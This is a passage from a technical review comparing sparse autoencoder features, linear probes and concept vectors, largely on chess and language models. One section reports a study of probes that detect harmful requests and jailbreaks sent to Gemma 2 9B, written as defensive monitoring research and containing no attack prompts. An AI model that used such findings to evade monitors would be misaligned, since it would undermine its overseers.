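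A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle that lies in a plane in different ways. In the best case, called capture, two features give the horizontal and vertical position of every point. The decoder's bias can shift the circle so that neither number has to be negative. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the circle, such as one day if the circle represents the days of the week. In dilution, many overlapping features are active for each point, and no small group accounts for the whole circle.

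Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Top-K SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active features per input. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more they became diluted. They then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Someone inspecting one of these features would see, for example, years ending in 7, and might not realise that the feature was part of a representation of time.

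Researchers can recover some of these groups by checking which features tend to be active together or to exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues found groups for temperature, colours and political bias this way, and one they had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain scientific measurements are. They regard the method as a workaround because features that take part in several curves blur the groups.

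A sparse concept vector can't represent a ring either, since it ranks all inputs along one line. It could still work on part of a curve, for example by ranking positions from a slightly exposed king to a very exposed one.

### Hierarchies

Many concepts are special cases of others, as a fork of king and queen in chess is a special case of a fork. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six types of SAE on the activations of image networks. For most of these types, they linked a specific feature to a general one if the general one was usually active when the specific one was.

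Even an ordinary Top-K SAE produced sensible groups, which covered about a third of its features. Most hierarchies had only two levels, but an SAE trained to reconstruct each activation at several levels of sparsity at once produced a deeper one. It had chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also had angels under birds, presumably because of the wings. Another type of SAE has a built-in hierarchy, but the features meant to be specific were often no more specific than the general ones above them.

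Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which both features are active but the general one gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent hierarchies may be more useful than a sparser one without them.

Zhang and colleagues tested hierarchies in which the correct nesting is known, because every word that begins with "st" also begins with "s". They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and matched each letter or prefix with the most selective feature that responded to at least 70% of its examples. Only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs stayed nested in the dictionary, and only 5% of the features matched to a single letter corresponded closely to that letter. The feature for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it was closer to "b near the start". This is a failure if the aim is to find human concepts, but "b near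 the start" may be the right answer if the aim is to find the network's own concepts, though it is difficult to recognise.

### Putting the contrast between plans inside the dictionary

Poupart's contrastive SAE for Leela Chess Zero combines a dictionary with the contrast between better and worse lines of play that Schut and colleagues used. Each input joins the activation for the current position to the activation for a later position, taken from either a better or a worse line. The code has two parts. The c-features should describe what the two lines have in common, and the d-features should describe how they differ. To encourage this, Poupart adds the following term to the usual loss:

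‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The superscripts + and − mark the better and worse lines, and ⊙ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate. The first part penalises c-features that differ between the lines, and the second penalises d-features that are active in both. If d⁺ = (2, 0, 1) and d⁻ = (0, 3, 1), only the third feature is active in both lines, so the second part is 1.

Swapping the two lines would leave this term unchanged, so it cannot train the SAE to distinguish the features of better lines from those of worse ones. Poupart therefore also trains a linear classifier on the d-features to make this distinction. In Schut and colleagues' program, the inequalities distinguish better lines from worse ones.

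The separation hardly worked. Even with all the features, a linear classifier's F1 score was 0.578, barely better than guessing. It was 0.537 with the c-features alone and 0.566 with the d-features alone. Poupart writes that the c-features did better, but the d-features are slightly ahead in the results table. The table fits the purpose of the design, so the error is probably in the text.

Poupart also interpreted some hand-picked features. One seemed to respond to the protection of pieces and another to threats by rooks. Both are familiar chess ideas, and hand-picked examples can't show how common such features are.

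### Recovering the board

Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries against facts that can be checked exactly. They used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Both models receive only a list of moves, so they must infer the board position. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

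Coverage measures whether individual features match individual facts. For each fact, such as "there is a white knight on f3", it takes the F1 score of the best single feature, then averages over all the facts. Board reconstruction allows several features to share the work. It uses every feature that is right at least 95% of the time about some fact, and predicts the fact whenever any of those features is active. The best results were:

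| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

SAEs trained on an untrained network scored much lower on both measures. Splitting would produce a gap like the one between coverage and reconstruction. A feature that responds only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4 is a reliable sign of both pieces, but it misses most positions with a knight on f3. Several such features together can recover the board even if none represents the knight alone. The probes had the advantage of labels for every fact, but their near-perfect scores show that the information was present in linear form and that the dictionaries had lost some of it.

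Some features represented more than a piece's location. One responded to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, and another to moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin.

The choice of SAE matters a lot, even at similar sparsity. Cao and colleagues compared their eight types at roughly 180 to 260 active features, and the board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Part of the difference may come from training, because they took five of the SAEs from Karvonen and colleagues and trained the other three on rescaled activations.

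They then used the dictionaries to detect illegal moves without labels. Their detector measures how far the network's activation moves with each turn and flags a move if these steps become unusually short from that point on. With the original activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time. Using codes from a gated SAE, the best of the eight, raised this to about 75%. A linear probe trained on labelled examples did much better, reaching 94%.

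### Tactics in Leela Chess Zero and Maia

Later researchers studied networks that play much better chess. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of copying the input. They used a similar sparse method for the attention layers, which pass information between squares. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to the same pattern. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05.

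This result suggests that interpreting a sparse concept vector neuron by neuron may be unreliable. It doesn't directly show that the vector as a whole is hard to interpret, because a combination of neurons can be much clearer than any one of them.

Lin and colleagues also wrote an exact rule for each selected feature and used precision and recall to check how well the feature matched it. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of cases satisfying the rule in which the feature is active.

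| Interpretation of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat by the opponent's queen to give checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The features recovered simple facts about the board almost perfectly but tactics only in part. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to splitting, where each feature covers a narrower pattern than the rule. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why about a third of the checkmate feature's activations don't fit its rule. A precision of 67% is still far better than chance for such a rare pattern, so the label is probably close to what the feature represents but not exact.

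The features can also help explain a mistake. In one position, White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues suppressed features one at a time and observed the effect on the moves and on later features. They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a defensive concern around the pawn on g2. An ordinary concept vector could not have revealed this chain of steps because it gives only one score for one layer.

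In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on Maia-3, a network that predicts the moves of human players. Many features responded to forks and pins, most strongly on the squares involved. Some made no sense until the researchers looked at which squares activated them. They published the first 20 features from each layer rather than picking the best, which makes the examples more convincing. However, they call the results preliminary and don't report precision or recall.

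Neither study shows that changing a feature can improve a network's play. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Dumb*, using Maia-2, an earlier version that takes the players' ratings as an input. They chose positions where the network blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. They then trained an SAE on the network's activations, used labels for known chess concepts to find the features most closely associated with each, and amplified those features. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. Schut and colleagues' amplification experiment had no such control, so this is better evidence that a network uses the concepts. However, the concepts all had names already, and finding them in the dictionary required labels.

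Jiao and colleagues also found that linear probes could detect 172 chess concepts with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting. When they retrained only the network's final layer, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%. The network contained the information needed to play better even when it played badly. A student in the teachability test may likewise already represent the concept and only need to learn to act on it. The parallel is imperfect because Maia-2 was trained to imitate weak players, while an early version of AlphaZero plays badly because it has little training.

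## Concept vectors and autoencoder features compared

A sparse concept vector and an SAE feature can both serve as detectors, since each gives a score to any new input. Researchers can therefore compare them on labelled data, first with inputs like the training examples and then with new kinds of input. Most published comparisons are between SAE features and ordinary linear probes, not Schut and colleagues' vectors. These results apply in part to sparse concept vectors, because a linear probe is also a single vector that scores activations with an inner product. But a probe usually puts weight on every neuron and is trained on hundreds of labelled examples.

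### 113 classification tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 text datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they recorded one layer's activation at the last token (a word or part of a word). Most of their results come from Google's Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both models already had public SAEs.

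Their SAE probes were k-sparse probes that used SAE features in place of neurons. They ran every training activation through the SAE's encoder, kept the k features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) on only those features. They used k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for better accuracy.

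The baselines were five standard methods applied to the original activations: logistic regression with and without first reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues scored every probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

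With this many methods and datasets, SAE probes were bound to come first on some dataset. The researchers therefore simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on separate validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added the SAE probes to the pool and chose again. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, in which a new method is worth adding only if it improves the final result.

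When data was plentiful and balanced, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score went down slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little improvement here, because an SAE's code loses some of the information in the activation. They hoped that a small set of meaningful features would help in harder conditions, where an ordinary probe might learn accidental patterns.

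| Condition | What they changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Best method with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
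| New kinds of input | Altered test texts for eight datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it was a poor guide to the best method. Newer SAEs did not clearly help either. Across eight SAE types released over about two years, probing scores rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically significant.

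Some apparent advantages of SAEs came from comparing them with weak baselines. On 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. These beat ordinary probes, which used only the last token, on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

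Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found that SAE features did better than ordinary probes on safety-related classification. The same objection applies here because, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, the SAE probes used many tokens while the ordinary ones used a single token.

Results for images are similar on familiar inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear classifier identified classes in a small image dataset with an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for a Top-K SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The classifier had more supervision, but its score shows that the information was present in linear form and that the SAE features made it harder to extract.

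### A feature that only worked in English

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the SAE probes did badly on altered texts because they relied on features with only an accidental connection to the task. They had language models describe the eight most useful features for each of three tasks and rank them by relevance. Removing the least relevant features raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but these gains were small compared with the fall in AUC on the altered texts. All eight features seemed necessary for the third task.

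The bigger problem was the relevant features themselves. In one task, where the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the examples used to write it, but the feature represented something narrower. This looks like another case of splitting. An ordinary probe can add up many weak signals, some of which may remain after translation.

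### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied one task in more depth, training probes to detect when a user is asking Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. The test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts and included new jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to get a model to comply. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

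An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A probe using one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The team had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a probe with only a few features would be less able to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

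The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's approximate reconstructions of the activations. Their AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for the new prompts. Reconstruction error averaged over ordinary text would barely reflect this loss.

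Smith and colleagues suspect some mixture of three causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the network's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. The dictionary may lack some of the right directions. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, so that using few features gives no protection against them. This experiment and other negative results led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

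The comparison favored the linear probe more than it appears to, because the team had first used SAE features to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Without this correction, the linear probe would probably have learned to detect question marks too.

A score of 0.999 on new inputs is also unusual. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data, and each score fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a different dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate how uncertain a language model's answers are. With one exception, they did no better on new datasets and tasks than a simple baseline that needs no labels.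 Linear probes have compared well with SAE features, but they may not work on new kinds of input.

### Recognising questions that have no answer

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a case study of a more abstract concept, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that neither method transfers consistently. They chose "answerability", whether a question can be answered from the information given, because it takes different forms in different settings. An equation is unanswerable if it contains an unknown variable, and a question about an actor's age is unanswerable if the actor doesn't exist.

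In one study, researchers used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, to select SAE features and train linear probes. On further SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probes about 90%. Results on other datasets varied widely. In the later of the two layers studied, several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on another set of passage questions, and some did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions.

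Some of the failures came from choosing the wrong features. The earlier layer's dictionary contained good features for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but they weren't the ones that worked best on SQuAD. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. A researcher with labels from only one dataset therefore had no good way to find the features that would generalise.

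### From ordinary chess to Chess960

The nearest test of Schut and colleagues' own kind of vector comes from chess. Lomasov and colleagues trained three detectors on 100 ordinary positions for each of six themes, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. They then tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled places. One detector was a sparse concept vector and one was a logistic regression, both applied to the activation at a single token. The third was a small neural network that used all the tokens. Averaging the published results over the six themes gives:

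| Detector | Ordinary chess | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 | Drop in points | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse concept vector | 82.1% | 73.9% | 8.2 | 72.0% |
| Logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 7.2 | 65.3% |
| Neural network | 62.5% | 55.1% | 7.4 | 59.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues suggest that "sparse representations transfer better than distributed patterns", because the concept vectors stayed the most accurate on Chess960. But they also started out the most accurate, and their accuracy fell slightly more than that of the other methods. Logistic regression lost less accuracy on four of the six themes. A fairer measure may be the share of its advantage over guessing that each method lost. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, that share was about 26% for the concept vectors and about 27% for logistic regression, which is practically the same.

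Sparsity can't explain the difference between the methods, because all three used an L1 penalty. The logistic regression also produces a sparse vector, and it differs from the concept vector mainly in its loss function.

The two accuracies may not measure the same thing. Logistic regression uses a fixed threshold to decide whether each position contains the theme. The concept vector is trained only to rank a position with the theme above one without it, and its loss includes no threshold. Lomasov and colleagues don't define accuracy for the concept vector, but if they counted correctly ranked pairs, its test was easier than the one for logistic regression.

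The size of this advantage can be estimated. Suppose the scores of positions with and without the theme follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold lies halfway between them. A detector that classifies a share a of single positions correctly then ranks this share of random pairs correctly:

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(a))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For logistic regression, 76.5% on single positions becomes 84.7% on pairs, and 69.3% becomes 76.2%. Both converted figures are higher than the concept vector's 82.1% and 73.9%, and both methods now lose about 8 points from the first figure to the second. The concept vector's whole lead could therefore come from the way the researchers measured it.

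The drop may have causes other than poor transfer. Concept vectors trained on Chess960 positions did no better on Chess960 than the ones trained on ordinary chess, and logistic regression did worse. This could be partly because there were only 40 training positions per theme instead of 100. But Lomasov and colleagues also suggest that the network interprets Chess960 positions less well, and a detector can't recover a concept that the network doesn't represent. Their suggestion fits the network's play, which is at grandmaster level in ordinary chess but much closer to amateur level in Chess960.

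### New combinations of familiar concepts

An input can also be new because it combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show why superposition makes such inputs hard for both linear probes and SAEs. Their argument depends on the fact that a concept can be encoded linearly without being linearly readable. A network can build each activation as a sum of concept directions, yet there may be no single vector that recovers a given concept from that sum.

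The earlier case of three concepts stored in two neurons, 120 degrees apart, shows the problem. Let their directions be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and suppose that each input contains two of them at varying strengths. Every training input contains either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3. The vector (1, 0.58) detects concept 1 perfectly in this data. Its score equals the strength of concept 1 minus the strength of concept 3, so it is positive when concept 1 is present and negative when concept 3 is.

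An input with concept 1 at strength 1 and concept 3 at strength 2 has activation (0, −1.74) and a score of about −1, so the vector misses concept 1. This happens whenever concept 3 is stronger than concept 1. No better vector was available, because no other direction would have separated the training data perfectly.

Adding the missing combination to the training data wouldn't solve this. Inputs with concept 1 would then cover 240 degrees of the plane, but a straight boundary can put at most 180 degrees on one side. Sparse concept vectors and the encoders of ReLU SAE features have the same limitation, because they also check whether a single weighted sum is above a threshold.

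The alternative is to solve for each input's sparse code separately. The three directions sum to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 4) all produce the same activation. Choosing the code with the smallest L1 norm gives the correct one, (1, 0, 2). This works for a combination that never appeared in training because it uses only the activation and the dictionary, not information about which concepts usually occur together.

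The same difference appears at larger scales. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. Ignoring constant factors, solving for the code requires about 920 neurons, while reading the concepts linearly requires about 20,000. A typical language model layer has around 4,000 neurons.

To test this, they generated artificial data with known concepts and left some combinations out of the training set. When they gave the solver the true dictionary, a classifier using its codes was about 97% accurate on the missing combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With up to 500 concepts, the solver still did better than a linear probe when it had to learn the dictionary as well (92% against 83%). With 10,000 concepts, it learned a poor dictionary and did worse than the probe. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

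The main problem was the SAE's dictionary, not its encoder. Keeping the dictionary but replacing the encoder with the per-input solver barely improved the results. Many of the dictionary's directions were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could give the right code.

The differences were small on real language models. Across eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for per-input codes, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for a Top-K SAE. These tests used familiar kinds of text, because no public natural-language benchmark leaves particular combinations of concepts out of the training data. Chess would be a good domain for such a benchmark, since a researcher can set up positions with almost any combination of features.

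Some separate evidence suggests that one direction can be too little. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) compared small neural networks with linear probes on three language models. The neural networks were better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones at every layer from the tenth onwards, although a single direction captured much of the signal. Superposition is one possible reason, but a curved representation could produce the same result.

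### Comparing SAEs with random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual tests of SAEs may not reveal it if the directions in their dictionaries are often wrong. They first trained four types of SAE on artificial activations with 100 coordinates, built from 3,200 known features. Each SAE had the right dictionary size and average number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, a Top-K SAE, recovered 43%.

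Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features. They compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had a random part:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's weights are random, while the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions are learned.
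- In the soft-frozen version, each dictionary direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The restricted SAEs scored close to the trained ones in the main results: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in a model's output. If a test measures whether an SAE has learned real features, the trained SAEs should do much better than the restricted ones.

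The soft-frozen version accounts for many of the closest matches. In a layer with 2,304 neurons, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature. A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore still learn a lot about the features' directions.

The stricter versions did worse on some tests. They accounted for about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and scored roughly 0.6 for editing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74. The gap was smallest for concept detection. At one sparsity setting, the best single feature from a random dictionary had an accuracy of 0.70, the same as a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance,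 much as about a thousand of AlphaZero's neurons should fit a depth-5 rollout by chance.

Measurement noise isn't the explanation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) repeated several standard evaluations of one SAE and found that probing scores with five features varied by at most 0.3%, so even a difference of 0.01 is meaningful. But a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

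### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

The main defence of SAEs is that they should be used to find unknown concepts, not to detect known ones. *Position* divides the evidence according to whether researchers know the concept in advance. Detecting basketball players and steering a model towards a named topic both start from a known concept, and both can be done well without an SAE. On this view, an SAE is more useful when the researcher has a question but doesn't know which concept will answer it.

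Movva and colleagues, for example, used an SAE to study what makes people click on headlines. They trained it on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

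In another example, Lindsey and colleagues used a closely related method to study how a language model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, and experiments that changed the model's activations supported this interpretation. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after guessing that this was the word to look for.

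*Position* also argues that unreliable features do less harm in discovery than in detection, where every miss is an error in the final result. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, researchers can label the headlines themselves and check, even if the feature missed half of the protest headlines.

Kantamneni and colleagues' experience partly supports this. One SAE feature led them to mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. Another showed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. They later found that logistic regression could reveal both problems, but in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a blog post about the study, they say SAEs made this much easier in practice. They also doubt logistic regression would have worked if the accidental pattern had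 been only the second or third strongest signal.

A commenter on the post doubted that even an ideal SAE, with a clear feature for everything the network represents, would do well in this kind of contest. If it wouldn't, the commenter argued, the results are little evidence of how useful SAEs are when researchers don't already know what they are looking for. Someone replied, agreeing that the results matter little to a person who only wants to discover features, but adding that an SAE is much less useful in practice if it captures the model's concepts and misses the ones people need.

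Another objection in the comments was that every task was tested at the same layer. If the network represents a concept clearly only at a different layer, an ordinary probe can compensate by combining many weak signals, but a probe limited to a few features can't. In a separate reply, a commenter agreed that this somewhat favours ordinary probes but doubted that it made a big difference.

Some results on known concepts are also positive. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that partly suppressing SAE features gave more precise control over individual concepts than doing the same to a model's own neurons.

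The defence does not fully cover chess. *Position* calls a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand, even if everyone understands it on seeing it. Protests and rabbits are unknown only in this sense, whereas Schut and colleagues were looking for ideas that no chess player had. A language model might label an SAE feature for such an idea with the nearest familiar concept, and checking that label against new positions would test the familiar concept instead of the new one. Teaching from prototypes needs no label, and researchers could use an SAE feature to choose the prototypes, just as they do with a concept vector.

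## Whether the same features appear in other models

An SAE feature is not worth teaching to anyone if it is only an artifact of one training run. Researchers check for this by training a second SAE, or examining a second model, and looking for a matching feature.

### Matching features from two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so the twelfth feature in one dictionary has no special connection to the twelfth in another. If both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, researchers can compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons. One dictionary contains a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the other contains b₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and b₂ = (0, 1). The cosine similarities are:

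| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.80 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Both a₁ and a₂ are closest to b₁. To give each feature its own partner, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.60, while the other pairing would total 0.96. Both pairs have a similarity of 0.80, above the usual threshold of 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees).

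This doesn't work for two different models, because their latent spaces have different neurons as axes and often different numbers of them. Researchers instead run both models on the same inputs and compare how active the features are. Suppose f is a feature from one chess network, g and h are features from another, and both networks process the same four positions:

| Feature | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Correlation with f |
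|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.98 |
| h | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.30 |

The match for f is g. A cruder measure, Jaccard similarity, ignores how strongly the features activate. It divides the number of inputs on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. This gives 2/2 = 1 for f and g, and 1/3 ≈ 0.33 for f and h.

Both measures depend on the inputs. If every bird in a set of photos is sitting on a branch, one model's bird feature can match another's branch feature perfectly.

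### The same model with different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The SAEs had different random seeds, and so different starting weights, but each had 32,768 features and received the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of one SAE to those of the other twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

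Only 42% of the features were shared between SAEs trained with different seeds. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Chance can't account for the matches, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

The share of features that appeared in only one run fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35% with nine seeds. Many of these features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. The feature paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to something else. So when a feature doesn't recur, the other run may have missed a meaningful feature.

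Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the percentage of features that SAEs shared, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than Top-K SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing up the latent space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

They attribute the instability to the SAE's loss function, which isn't convex, so training can settle on different solutions from different starting points. Schut and colleagues find concept vectors by solving a convex program, so the result shouldn't depend on a random seed in this way. Concept vectors are unstable because changing the examples can move all the weight from one neuron to another that carries similar information.

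A shared seed can also make features look more stable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. They suspect this influenced another group's finding that features match between neighbouring layers.

### Keeping features close to the data

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to stabilise dictionaries by limiting which directions a feature can take. An ordinary SAE can learn any direction, including ones unlike any real activation. In an archetypal SAE, each feature must be a weighted average of activations, with no negative weights. If the only activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), a feature could be (0.5, 1.5), which is a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second. It could not be (1, −1), which would need a negative weight on the second.

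Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first summarised the data as 32,000 cluster centres. They also made a relaxed version that allows small departures from the averages. On DINOv2, an image network from Meta, the average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs was 0.54 for a Top-K SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Both accounted for about 89% of the variation in the activations.

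Part of this gain may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each feature starts at a cluster centre instead of a random direction. If the runs used the same centres, they also began with the same dictionary. The archetypal features are also less spread out. Their stable rank, which measures how many dimensions they effectively fill, was 5.9, compared with 141.6 for the Top-K SAE. Directions that fill fewer dimensions are more similar to one another, which makes a good match easier to find.

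A test with known answers gives better evidence that the features improved. Fel and colleagues made image collages of four objects each and checked whether single features could detect the objects. With DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.81 for the Top-K SAE.

### Sparse coding without a trained encoder

The encoder may also cause instability, because it estimates each code in a single step and the SAE then adjusts its dictionary to fit these imperfect codes. The method in *Beyond SAEs* has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the sparse code that best fits the current dictionary, then removes shrinkage by recalculating the strengths of the chosen features without the L1 penalty. It updates the dictionary using these codes and repeats the process. It also penalizes features that are active together for pointing in nearly the same direction.

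Across two image models and two language models, matched features from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six types of SAE. Compared with the best SAE on each measure, the gains were 1.9% for cosine similarity and 13.3% for correlation, so the main improvement was in how consistently the features were active.

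By itself, solving for each code separately gave an average cosine similarity of only 0.29 for the largest Pythia-160M dictionary and left most of the features unused. Recalculating the strengths raised the similarity to 0.84, but the dictionary then contained about 3,200 near-duplicates, which can inflate a stability score by giving a feature several potential matches. The extra penalty removed them and lowered the similarity to 0.81.

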